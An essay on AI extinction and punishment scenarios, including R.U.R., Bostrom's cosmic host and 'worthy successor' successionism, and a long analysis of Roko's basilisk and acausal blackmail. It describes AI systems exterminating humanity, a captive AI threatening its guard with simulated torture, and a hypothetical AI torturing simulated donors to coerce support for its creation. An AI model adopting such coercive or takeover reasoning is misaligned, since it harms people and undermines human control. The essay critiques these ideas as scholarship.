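In most extinction scenarios the AI is indifferent to people, so it does not kill or spare them because of what they have done. In a minority of arguments and stories, human conduct or worth decides the outcome. In some, an AI destroys humanity as a punishment or treats people as people have treated animals. In others, AI systems or some wider community of minds hold our behaviour against us, or a worthier kind of being replaces us.

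### Extermination as punishment

In *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a lecture to a gathering of German Catholics on whether machines may think, Wendland (2022) lists three motives that popular dystopias give an AI for getting rid of humanity. It might want to punish "our shameful behavior", to stop people from switching it off, or to act on a calculation that things would go better without us. Only the first motive is retribution, which means punishment given because people deserve it. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would kill people whether or not they had done wrong.

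Wendland names no particular story, but Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", fits his description. Robots do all the work, and people have given up both labour and having children. The robots decide that people live off them like parasites, and they kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do. They have a standard, hard work, and they spare the one man who meets it. But they keep no record of anybody's deeds, and they spare Alquist partly because they want him to go on building, much as Sable spares some workers in the 2025 book because they are useful.

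In the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), an alien called Klaatu says that his people have given robots an irrevocable power to act against any planet that commits aggression. Earth may run its own affairs, but the robots will destroy it if it extends its violence into space. This is deterrence, meaning punishment threatened or given to change behaviour. As with Jonah's forty-day warning to Nineveh, the threat is unfulfilled when the story ends. However, the robots act automatically at the first sign of violence, so it would be too late for a planet to repent afterwards.

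Wendland objects to such stories on the grounds that a digital computer contains no thinking subject. A speed camera detects offences without thinking, but it punishes nobody, since people wrote the law and collect the fine. Even a conscious machine would be an unlikely judge, because it would have to care enough about right and wrong to punish vice, yet overlook the innocence of infants. Voltaire's question about the infants killed at Lisbon applies to an AI that punishes humanity as much as it did to Malagrida's claim that the earthquake was divine punishment.

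### The argument from our treatment of animals

In *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests looking at how people treat less intelligent animals to see how superintelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people, though he admits that the analogy is imperfect. Hinton told an interviewer in 2025 that anyone who wants to know what life is like for a species that isn't the cleverest should ask a chicken. Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, asks how much we worry about a hornets' nest that we destroy, and imagines that within 200 years a superintelligence might see us as ants and dispose of us without meaning to. He does not expect this to happen.

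All three start from the premises that people treat less intelligent animals badly and that a superintelligence would stand to us roughly as we stand to those animals. To conclude that it would treat us badly too, they need a reason why it would behave as we do.

The AI might be as powerful and unconcerned as the people who clear the orangutans' forest in the 2025 book's analogy. Our treatment of animals would then only be evidence of how the powerful treat those they don't care about, and a species of gentle vegetarians would be in just as much danger.

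Alternatively, the machine might learn from us. Companies train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and a system could pick up the rule that the clever may use the less clever. In Čapek's play, when Alquist asks the robots why they killed everyone, one replies that anyone who wants to be like people has to kill and rule, and tells him to read history. Our conduct would then help cause our deaths by setting a bad example, not by giving the machine grounds to punish us. But the same writing includes laws against cruelty and arguments for vegetarianism, and Harari's comparison gives no reason to expect a machine to learn one lesson rather than the other.

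The comparison comes closest to a judgment when people use it to say that we would deserve such treatment. Someone who defends factory farming on the ground that humans are more intelligent could hardly complain if something more intelligent farmed them. This is a good argument about consistency. It has a moral standard and an enormous record of conduct to judge, since people kill roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food, but only the person making the argument is judging.

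A machine is hard to cast as humanity's judge. If it doesn't care about chickens, it has no reason to avenge them. If it cares about them because they can suffer, it has the same reason to care about people, and it could rescue the chickens by closing the farms. A machine that counted only total suffering might decide to remove the species that causes so much of it, but it would be killing people to prevent harm rather than to punish them, and it would kill vegetarians too.

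### Machines with a grievance

People could also wrong the machines themselves. In *The New Adam and Eve*, a very short story in his own newsletter, Twyman (2025) imagines an AI called Caesar that is about to release "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that existing immune systems might fail to recognise. Caesar accuses people of having made AI systems suffer through their prompts. Another AI, Carmen Delgado, pleads for the one man who listened to her distress. With seconds to go, Caesar agrees to spare him and his close family. Everyone else dies, and the family's descendants live in captivity.

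This story comes closer to a final judgment than any of the extinction scenarios. Caesar judges by a standard, and the man's kindness changes his fate. Delgado's plea also recalls Abraham's for Sodom, though here a good man saves only his own household. But the AIs start training themselves to remember every instance of distress only after the killing, too late to use them as evidence. Caesar is also a poor judge. He spares the man partly because he might be useful, and condemns his "woke" relations because they remind him of a writer who bored him. The man he spares writes a lonely newsletter, as Twyman does, so Twyman has more or less written a story in which someone like him is spared.

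A serious argument of this kind would need AI systems that people can wrong, and later systems that know about the wrong, care about it and have the power to act. Wendland reports that almost no researcher expects present digital computers to develop conscious experience. He worries that campaigners might win rights for machines that only imitate feeling, or that people might dismiss conscious machines as good imitations. In the second case, people could wrong those machines for years without noticing.

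Later AI systems could easily learn from stored conversations that people had wronged earlier ones, but it is less clear why they would care. People learn from their families and nations to resent what others did to their ancestors, and nobody knows whether an AI system would feel any kinship with its predecessors. The strongest objection is that most people have never trained a model, and many have never used one, so a machine that punished humanity for the treatment of AI would mostly be punishing bystanders.

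Some people have hoped that AI would reward them rather than punish them. Wendland describes Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in California to worship a human-made AI god. Its founders expected the god to show them gratitude for creating it. The church closed after five years and gave away its remaining money.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, thinks it would be wrong to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he warned that systems held in an inferior position might eventually assert their place as our successors. That would be more like a slave revolt than a trial, because the systems would be seeking freedom, whether or not they also wanted retribution.

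### Bostrom's cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the danger of AI, has since suggested that we may owe something to minds far beyond Earth. His *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) defines the cosmic host as the entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or beings who run our world as a computer simulation. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways it could. For example, if the universe is infinite, it should contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

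Such a host might influence us even if it could not reach us. If it controls places we care about and bases what it does there on its predictions of our behavior, then knowing this gives us a reason to consider its wishes. Its members could also predict one another's choices and settle on common norms, as countries did with the Geneva Conventions.

Bostrom argues that we would have reason to respect these norms because breaking them might harm our interests and might also be wrong. By analogy, a traveller on a night train who is strong enough to shut the window may still have a moral reason to leave it open if everyone else in the compartment wants it open. And if moral truths do not depend on anyone's opinion, a host that knows far more than we do about other things is more likely to have found them. He concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a good "cosmic citizen", and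 that insisting on our own values at all costs may be arrogant.

This gives the host a moral standard and perhaps the role of judge, but Bostrom describes no verdict. The host has predictions instead of a record. Any consequences would presumably fall on a civilisation as a whole, though Bostrom mentions religious views in which God shapes the fate of individual souls after death.

If the host did pass judgment on us, it might object to a halt. Bostrom thinks it may want us to build a superintelligence, because it could influence our part of the universe far more effectively through one based here. It may also dislike delays that make it more likely we never build one. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer about a year ahead of its rivals stops voluntarily to check its safety mechanisms. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to impose a global moratorium. He thinks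 the moratorium would be more likely to prevent superintelligence for good, because public hostility and the power of the enforcing agencies might grow while it lasted. A prohibition like the one the October 2025 signatories want could therefore offend the host. Bostrom adds that the host may also prefer us to solve alignment first, if waiting does not risk our never building superintelligence.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that the idea may be mostly unfalsifiable, since it depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs want and whether aliens and machines would come to think alike. Bostrom himself raises a more damaging objection in an appendix. If failures of alignment usually produce AIs with the same goal, and most of the host consists of such AIs, the host may prefer that our attempt at alignment fail too. The only reason to follow a norm that approved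 of our building the machine that killed us would be the power of those who held it. Bostrom calls his paper a draft and says that it leaves out other relevant considerations.

In *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon welcomes the paper as evidence that secular thinkers cannot keep trusting in a superhuman future while denying that anything like God exists now. But a host made up of runaway AIs would resemble God only in power, whereas people who look forward to a last judgment expect the judge to be good.

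### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research company and a podcast, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence "so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it" govern and decide the future of life. The philosopher Émile Torres quotes this definition in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, which attacks the idea. In September 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the subject in New York, and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He described consciousness as a flame that humanity carries like a torch, and asked whether we are the best carrier.

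He argues that consciousness and moral value matter whatever body they come in, that a machine could have far more of both than humanity, and that whatever has the most should control the future. People who accept all three premises may conclude that we should hand the world to machines even if we die out. One researcher from a major AI company told the Vox reporter that he could accept extinction because the machines had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on.

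In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says that we should embrace it with courage and pride. Torres replies that what will happen is different from what ought to happen. Doctors resist death even though it is inevitable. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants because they inherit our culture, and that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants. But most people are attached to particular children and grandchildren, and would not feel consoled if strangers with the same opinions replaced them.

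In these arguments, humanity would lose its place for being second best, without having done anything wrong. The table compares the arguments and stories with a final judgment.

| Text | Judge | Moral standard | Record of deeds | Different fates by desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | The robots | Hard work | No | Yes, for one man |
| *The Day the Earth Stood Still* | Robot police | Peace between planets | No | Only between planets |
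| The animal comparison | Only the person who makes it | Treatment of the weak, in some versions | Yes, in those versions | No |
| Twyman's story | Caesar | Kindness to AI systems | Only afterwards | Yes, but capriciously |
| Bostrom's paper | Possibly the host | Cosmic norms, unknown to us | No; predictions | None described |
| Faggella's successor | Whoever approves it | Worth, not conduct | No | No |

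### Who sets the standard of worth

Faggella defines a worthy successor as one that "you", meaning the people it would replace, would gladly prefer, so humans judge the machine. Some guests at the symposium might approve of such a machine, but the Vox reporter thinks the average person would find their view repugnant, and the guests cannot consent for everybody else. By this definition, a machine that most people rejected would not be a worthy successor. Yet Torres also quotes Faggella as saying that whatever has the most sentience should be "running the show", which leaves people no right to refuse.

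The Vox reporter answers that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. But if the machines were conscious, their lives would be valuable to them too, so this cannot show that ours matter more. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required human bodies, and appeals instead to a preference for one's own kind, like the preference for one's family. Such a preference needs limits, since people have used it to excuse cruelty to foreigners. Here, though, it only has to justify people's refusal to die.

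The third premise is the weakest. If scientists discovered that some people feel joy and pain twice as intensely as everyone else, nobody would conclude that those people should govern, let alone that the rest should die out to make room for them. If happy machines would add value to the universe, they could do so alongside us.

People can also want machines to govern without wanting them to replace us. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* distinguishes successionism from "handoverism", the view that humans might serve their own interests best by putting aligned AIs in charge. Its example is an election in which one candidate is an AI more honest, wise and kind than its human rivals. Voters would still judge the candidates by human welfare. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi replies that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. He thinks every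 alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all.

Yudkowsky shares more of the successionists' values than his warnings suggest. Torres quotes him as saying that he would in principle sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences who cared about each other and were having fun. He added that this is not the choice we face, and in another interview he said he was concerned that the replacement "won't be better". So he disagrees with the successionists partly about what such machines would be like. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Faggella interviewed for *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, sees humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. But Wendland's perfect imitators would seem conscious and feel nothing. If people stepped aside for them, they would give up the world to machines worth less than a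 mouse by Faggella's own standard.

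## Roko's basilisk and the idea of a secular hell

### A benevolent AI that tortures donors

The robots in *R.U.R.* and Twyman's Caesar punish people because of grievances against them. In July 2010 a contributor writing as Roko suggested on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality that Yudkowsky had founded, that an AI might torture people because it was benevolent. According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, Roko was then an intern at Yudkowsky's institute, which was called the Singularity Institute at the time.

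A day earlier, Roko had written about a problem facing the institute's donors. If they thought its work was the most important in the world, they had to give it everything they could, but some had partners who threatened to leave them over the money. His second post offered a solution and introduced the threat along the way.

1. People may one day build a superintelligence whose goal is to do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Yudkowsky had proposed this goal and called it coherent extrapolated volition.
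2. Such an AI would save an enormous number of lives. More than 150,000 people die every day, so it would want to have existed as early as possible.
3. It could not send a message to people who lived before it. But some of them could work out how it would behave, and if they expected it to punish them, they would give more to bring it about safely.
4. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing "all potential donors who knew about existential risks", meaning dangers that could end humanity, but who gave less than their whole disposable income to reduce them.
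5. It could punish people who had already died by building accurate simulations of them and torturing those.

Roko imagined a future of "fun and plenty" for people who now ignore the danger and a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those trying to reduce it. Giving more out of fear would make things worse, since the threat works on donors who reason that way. He admitted that the punishment would be unjust but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most good, so they might consider the torture of a few thousand donors a small harm compared with 150,000 deaths a day.

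In later retellings, the AI threatens anyone who has heard of it and doesn't help to build it. Roko himself wrote about a narrower group, donors who knew of the danger. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the LessWrong blog's own account of the affair, he added that the AI would be especially likely to single out people who had thought about this argument.

Roko's solution was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate the winnings, which he thought would fulfil his side of the bargain. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that could happen does happen in some branch of the universe, so a ticket-holder is sure to win in one of them. When a reader asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". The plan is only worth trying for people who accept that interpretation and also think a donation in one branch fulfils the bargain in all the others.

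### Threats from an AI that does not exist yet

A man who cheats on his taxes may reasonably fear a future inspector who is still at school. When she catches him, she will have reasons to punish him that don't depend on his having feared her, such as the law and the need to discourage other cheats. Roko's AI would have no such reason, because by the time it could punish anyone it would already exist. To explain why it would still punish people, Roko used a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky had proposed.

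According to causal decision theory, the most popular account among specialists, people should choose the act with the best effects. Critics often challenge it with a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a clear box. It also puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that you will take only that box, but leaves the closed box empty if it predicts that you will take both. On the causal theory you should take both, since your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. But people who reason like this almost always find the closed box empty, while those who leave the $1,000 behind almost always get $1 million.

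The prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty. LessWrong gives a version in which two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both betray each other. If only one betrays, the traitor gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. But if you are playing against an exact copy of yourself, the copy will do whatever you do, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and you should cooperate.

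Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, recommends leaving the $1,000 and cooperating with the copy. Someone who follows it chooses as if she were determining the result of her reasoning both in her own head and in any accurate prediction of it. The theory is unfinished, and Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on it defers the formal statement.

If agents can cooperate in this way, one of them might also threaten the other. In LessWrong's example, Alice lives now and Bob is a program that will run after her death. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she hates if she didn't. Alice knows this because she has read Bob's code, so she may pay even though he never contacts her. People on LessWrong call this acausal blackmail, because nothing the blackmailer does causes the victim's fear. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would not punish Alice,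 since punishing her after her death could achieve nothing, and she would know this from his code. The threat works only if Bob would keep such a commitment and Alice can tell that he would.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied in a furious comment, partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and told him not to think about blackmail by superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive for it. Within about four hours after the post appeared, he had deleted it and the discussion, and left a notice that it had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He also banned the subject, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

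One reader had compared the post with a 1988 story by David Langford about an image that destroys the minds of people who see it. Another named it "Roko's basilisk" in 2011, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The ban made the idea famous. For years, RationalWiki was almost the only place to read about it, and many outsiders concluded that LessWrong's users must believe it because their founder had forbidden them to discuss it.

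Yudkowsky later gave a different explanation on Reddit. He wrote that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko and that Roko's scenario was obviously wrong, but that he had worried somebody might find a version that worked. Since nobody could benefit from knowing such a version, he thought it wrong to share the idea at all. He compared Roko to the vandals in Langford's story, who paint the deadly image on walls.

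Yudkowsky's 2010 comment supports part of this. He already argued there that people should ignore such blackmail, and he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". So he did not believe Roko's argument, but he took the general type of threat seriously.

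Roko's purpose has caused as much confusion as Yudkowsky's reaction. When the ban ended, Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, tried to correct the record in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015). According to Bensinger, Roko argued that people should never build such an AI, not that they should help build it to escape torture. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates rather than more money, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that ruled out threats against the people trying to prevent disaster.

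Bensinger had an interest in defending his employer's reputation, but he relies on Roko's own words, and RationalWiki, which has no such interest, also quotes Roko's request for a change of goal. Bensinger's account may still be slightly oversimplified. Roko also told worried donors how to escape the punishment by buying a lottery ticket, which would be odd if he was only criticising a design. He seems to have thought that nobody should build the AI but that somebody might.

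### Pascal's wager and the AI that punishes helpers

Critics usually compare the basilisk with an argument by the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal. Pascal thought that a person who can't tell whether God exists should live as a believer. If God exists, the believer gains an infinitely happy life, and if not, he loses only a finite amount. Even a small chance that God exists therefore makes belief the better bet.

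The same calculation applies to the basilisk. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that an AI will one day inflict a loss of a billion units on her unless she helps create it. Her expected loss from refusing is 1,000 units. If helping would take 100 units of her time and money, she should help.

But she has considered only one of the AIs that might exist. If she thinks another AI is equally likely to inflict the same loss on people who did help, her expected loss from refusing is still 1,000 units. Her expected loss from helping is now 1,100, the 100 she spends plus the 1,000 she risks, so refusing is better by 100.

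Helping can be the worse bet even if the first AI is slightly more likely than the second. It is the better bet only if the chance of the first exceeds the chance of the second by more than one in ten million, because that difference multiplied by a billion gives the 100 units lost by helping. If the chance of the first is one in a million, the chance of the second has to be less than nine-tenths of that. Nobody can make such a precise estimate about the motives of machines that don't exist.

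A defender of the basilisk could reply that the two AIs are not equally plausible, because almost any AI with a goal would have wanted to exist sooner, while one that punished its makers would need a peculiar motive. This is reasonable, but an AI could have ordinary motives for punishing helpers. An AI with a rival design would want people not to have helped the first one, and an AI that cared about human welfare might want to discourage people from giving in to blackmail. Roko's AI is also unusual, since it has to care about humanity and be willing to torture humanity's benefactors.

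Philosophers have raised this "many gods" objection against Pascal for centuries. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. Roko came to accept the objection, and in 2020 he compared the basilisk with Pascal's wager and said that both fail because of it.

Pascal's version has a further difficulty, because any chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite average loss. The woman therefore could not compare her choices once there was an AI of each kind. Roko's punishment was enormous but presumably finite, so his argument allows the sums above.

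Even when the stakes are finite, someone who always follows expected-value calculations is easy to exploit. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) begins with a dialogue by Bostrom in which a mugger promises Pascal an astronomically large reward in return for his wallet. Pascal hardly believes him, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had described a similar problem in 2007, so he was among the people least likely to accept an argument with this structure. Many people would sooner conclude that the calculation is wrong than give the mugger their money, though philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it.

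One answer is to examine the small probability more closely. RationalWiki lists conditions that must all hold for the basilisk to work, including that a human can usefully model a superintelligence, that this particular AI will exist, that it can reconstruct people from the little data that survives, that it has no better use for its resources, and that timeless decision theory is correct. If six independent conditions each have a one-in-ten chance, the probability that all of them hold is one in a million, and some of the listed conditions deserve far less than one in ten.

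Roko's argument differs from Pascal's in other ways too. Unlike Pascal, who wanted to persuade his readers, Roko wanted to stop a project. Pascal's bet is mostly about a reward, with hell in the background, whereas the donors in Roko's post can hope only to escape punishment. The gambler's decision has no effect on whether God exists, but the basilisk is a threat only if enough people build it. If everyone who heard the argument refused to help, they would all be safe, while a frightened donor who pays for the AI helps create the only thing that could punish him.

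### Objections to the threat itself

The many gods objection would apply even if the threat were credible. Yudkowsky and others have also argued that the AI would have no reason to carry it out.

In 2014 he gave the simplest argument against the basilisk. Torturing people for what they did decades ago uses up resources and cannot change the past, so an AI that already existed would gain nothing by it. He conceded that this argument is less decisive than it looks. Anyone who rejects causal decision theory because it recommends betraying a copy of oneself has given up the principle behind the argument, and may have to accept that an agent could sensibly carry out an old threat.

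Yudkowsky's other argument does not depend on which decision theory is right. A blackmailer would always prefer to be feared without having to carry out the threat. Parents who warn a child in November that naughty children get an empty stocking have had any benefit from the warning by Christmas Eve, and they nearly always fill the stocking. They would have a reason to leave it empty only if the child knew them well enough to detect a bluff and would have behaved differently if they were bluffing. In the same way, a person could give the AI a reason to carry out its threat only by modelling it well enough to tell a bluff from a real commitment. Yudkowsky thought that nobody, including himself, knew enough to do this even by trying.

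People can also refuse to give in to blackmail as a matter of policy. A blackmailer who knows in advance that you will ignore a threat gains nothing by making it and would be worse off for carrying it out. Yudkowsky has explained how this could work against unfair demands more generally. Suppose two people can share $10 only if they agree on a split, and one of them refuses to take less than $6. If the other gives in slightly less often than five times in six, the greedy player averages slightly less than the $5 an even split would give.

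The policy protects people less well if the blackmailer cannot tell who has adopted it. Suppose that an AI threatens a hundred people, that each donation is worth ten units to it, and that each punishment costs it one. If ten people donate, it gains 100 units and spends 90 punishing the rest, including those who adopted the policy, so the threat is worthwhile. If only nine donate, it loses. The reply in RationalWiki is that an AI that can't tell who would refuse and who would donate can't have simulated either accurately, so the people it tortured would not be the people it had threatened.

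A minority thinks the question is still open. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a dissenting post on the same blog, calls the usual reasons for dismissing this kind of extortion inconclusive, and suggests that an argument can have power over people simply because knowing it predictably changes what they do. By LessWrong's own account, nobody has formally defined a situation in which blackmail never benefits the blackmailer. This gap in the theory is no reason to be afraid, because a person who can't reliably commit to refusing blackmail can't reliably model a superintelligence either.

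Two further objections concern whether this AI would be benevolent. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that tortured its friends could not count as friendly, because torture and blackmail are contrary to what people value. He said that if a design looked likely to behave that way, he would build a different one. Roko could accept this, since he was asking for a different design. The novelist Charles Stross points out that if the AI develops by repeatedly improving a simpler program, people alive now are only its remote ancestors. He compares blaming them for its late arrival to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for what her descendant did.

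### The basilisk compared with hell

The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* bluntly describes the basilisk as basically the deal that most religions offer, in which a benevolent superintelligence will torture you for all eternity if you don't support its plans. The table compares Roko's version with the traditional Christian doctrine of hell, which has many variants.

| | Traditional Christian hell | Roko's basilisk |
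|---|---|---|
| Desert | People deserve it for their sins | Nobody deserves it, and Roko calls it unjust |
| Proportion | Worse sinners suffer more | As much pain as it takes to change behaviour |
| Duration | Everlasting | Left open by Roko; endless in many retellings |
| Knowledge | Increases guilt | Creates the danger |
| Mercy | God forgives those who repent before death | None, though paying may help |
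| Identity | The same person, risen from the dead | A simulated copy |

The basilisk resembles a final judgment more than any of the extinction scenarios do, since it has a judge, something like a record in the simulations, and different fates for different people. But Roko's AI does not sort people by what they deserve, and it would be hardest on some of those who had done most to help it. A man who beats his dog and has never heard of existential risk would enjoy the fun and plenty, while a nurse who knew about the danger and gave a third of her income might be tortured for not giving the rest.

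The severity of the punishment doesn't depend on guilt either. Theologians who defend an everlasting hell have to explain how a finite life could earn it, and some, including Anselm of Canterbury and Thomas Aquinas, answered that an offence against an infinite God is infinitely serious. Many Christians find this unconvincing and expect the damned to cease to exist or eventually to be saved. A blackmailing AI instead has to make its threat large enough to outweigh the victim's doubt. If a donor gives the threat a one-in-a-million chance of being real, and giving would be as bad for her as 100 units of pain, the AI must threaten more than 100 million units to move her. The less she believes in the threat, the worse it has to be, although her doubt does not make her any guiltier.

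Most defenders of hell think of it as retribution, whereas the basilisk would punish purely for deterrence. The most damaging objection to the basilisk is that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people once it existed. This objection doesn't apply to hell, because a retributive judge doesn't need to gain anything and the sinner's guilt remains after the sin is over. The usual moral objection to hell is that nobody could deserve it. That doesn't apply to the basilisk, because the argument for it doesn't claim that anyone deserves punishment.

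Preachers have also used hell as a deterrent. Origen, a third-century Christian theologian who hoped that God's punishments would heal sinners, thought it unwise to explain this to everyone, because even the fear of eternal punishment barely restrained some people. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about bluffing, since the fear would deter people whether or not the punishment was eternal. But Origen's God would show mercy out of love for sinners, whereas Yudkowsky's blackmailer would spare its victims only to avoid the effort of punishing them.

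Roko's scenario could still include something that looks like mercy. A donor who had held back for years would have no reason to start giving unless it reduced her punishment, so a sensible blackmailer would let people make up for missed donations, as a creditor accepts a late payment. Maimonides' penitent has to admit his wrong and resolve never to repeat it, but the donor only has to pay, even if she resents doing so.

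Believers in bodily resurrection have to explain why someone God rebuilds centuries after death is the same person and not a replica. Some Christians answer that the soul survives in between. Roko's simulated copy raises the same problem, but he could not appeal to a soul. He was writing for people who held, as Yudkowsky does, that a person is a pattern of information and that an exact copy is just as much that person as the original. Anyone who rejects this view may think the AI would be torturing an innocent stranger with someone else's memories.

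RationalWiki concludes that the threat is meaningless to people who reject that view of identity. This goes too far, because Roko's targets were altruists. People who give away their income to save strangers would presumably also pay to spare a stranger from torture, even one who mistakenly believed she was them. In an example by Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, there are no copies, and an evil AI tortures puppies unless a man in New York buys the complete works of a science fiction writer. The copy theory gives selfish people a reason to be afraid as well.

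### Why did you tell me?

The American essayist Annie Dillard, in *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974), recalls reading about an Inuit hunter who asked a missionary priest whether he would go to hell if he did not know about God and sin. When the priest said no, the hunter asked why the priest had told him about them.

Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) also compares the basilisk to an older Christian debate about whether people who had never heard of Christianity could be saved. Christians who thought such people could not be saved had an urgent reason to send missionaries. Others thought that God would judge people by what they knew. In Luke's gospel, a servant who knew his master's wishes and ignored them gets many blows, and one who didn't know gets few. The Quran says that God never punishes a people before sending them a messenger. On these views,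 knowledge makes a sin worse but the ignorant can still do wrong and answer for it, whereas in Roko's scenario ignorance protects people completely.

The priest could answer the hunter that he came to offer him something good, and that the danger comes with it. But Yudkowsky thought that nobody gained anything by hearing about the basilisk, so he deleted the post. *Roko’s Wager* (2022), a short story about the basilisk in Sci Phi Journal, describes the result as "a kind of reverse-evangelism", in which believers have to keep their news to themselves.

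Roko could have answered the hunter differently. He was writing for some of the few people who might one day design such an AI, and he told them about the danger so that they would choose another design. If they did, nobody would be punished, including those who had read about it. That is a good reason to tell an engineer, but not to tell everyone on a public website, and the angriest part of Yudkowsky's comment was about Roko posting the idea publicly.

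### Singler's analysis

*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler 2018) is the main scholarly study of the affair. The anthropologist Beth Singler wrote it while she was at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge. It examines what the thought experiment owes to older religious arguments and how people on the forum reacted to it. Singler argues that they expected the "Singularity", a common name for a future superintelligence or its arrival, to be a being with agency, and that this expectation is an example of implicit religion. She is interested in the tension between this implicit religion and the community's open atheism. Its members deride religion and contrast it with the human rationality they say they want to perfect.

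Singler described her approach earlier, in the conference abstract *Don't read this post* (2016). She examines how forums like LessWrong draw a boundary between the religious and the secular, and how arguments with a theological shape show them doing it. She says she will not debate whether Roko's argument is valid. She notes that some members dismissed the basilisk as a reworking of Pascal's wager, others as a way to raise money for Yudkowsky's institute, and others as a fairy tale.

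The claim that the basilisk owes something to religion needs evidence, and the idea's documented sources are mostly not religious. RationalWiki traces it to two posts that Stuart Armstrong wrote for LessWrong earlier in 2010. In one, a captive AI threatens its guard with simulated torture. The other introduced acausal blackmail as a consequence of Yudkowsky's theory, which Yudkowsky had explained at a workshop. Roko may still have found endless torture for the uncooperative easier to imagine because he grew up in a culture that had long taught it, though this would be hard to prove. Bensinger thinks commentators read religion into the idea, giving in to a temptation to "round off weird ideas to the nearest religious trope".

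The basilisk had few believers, but her claim about implicit religion doesn't depend on their number. She bases it on the expectation of a superintelligence that acts, which is much more common on LessWrong. Expecting a powerful agent to act isn't religious in itself, since people in a small country may expect a large neighbour's government to have plans for them. To establish the claim, someone would have to show that the expectation gives people what a religion gives its members. Some donors were apparently ready to risk their relationships for the institute, which is evidence of strong commitment, but it is unclear whether this distinguishes them from volunteers in a political campaign, for example.

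Singler is more persuasive about the reaction. LessWrong's members prided themselves on discussing anything, and then found that their founder had forbidden a subject because knowing about it might harm them. Religions have taboos on dangerous knowledge, but governments also keep the recipes for nerve agents secret for secular reasons, and Yudkowsky gave a reason of that kind.

She also points to the basilisk's utilitarianism, which has nothing to do with Christianity. She told The Last Word on Nothing that utilitarianism attracts technologists because its emphasis on numbers "can elide the messier aspects of human experience". Roko's AI tortures people because it calculates that the benefits outweigh the suffering. Aquinas would have found that monstrous, since he believed the damned suffer for what they did, not to increase overall welfare.

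### How many people were frightened

There is limited evidence that the basilisk caused distress, and later accounts reported more cases than Roko did. Roko wrote that one person at the institute had suffered terrible nightmares about such an AI. In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky referred to "at least some readers". In 2014, David Auerbach wrote in Slate that several LessWrong users had had nightmares and come close to breakdown. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, which calls the belief "even more unhinged than it sounds", quotes Auerbach's claim. Yudkowsky may have known of cases that Roko did not mention, so the larger number could be right, but nobody has named the people or counted them.

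Later statements conflict about how much distress the basilisk caused. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that, as far as he knew, it had never "bitten" anyone. Gwern, a well-known LessWrong user, wrote that only a few members seemed to take it very seriously and that outsiders described the victims confidently without knowing any. But RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article because distressed readers kept emailing them for help. Roko left LessWrong and wrote a few months later that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". He put the chance that they would harm him at about one in 500, which is two thousand times the figure in the example above.

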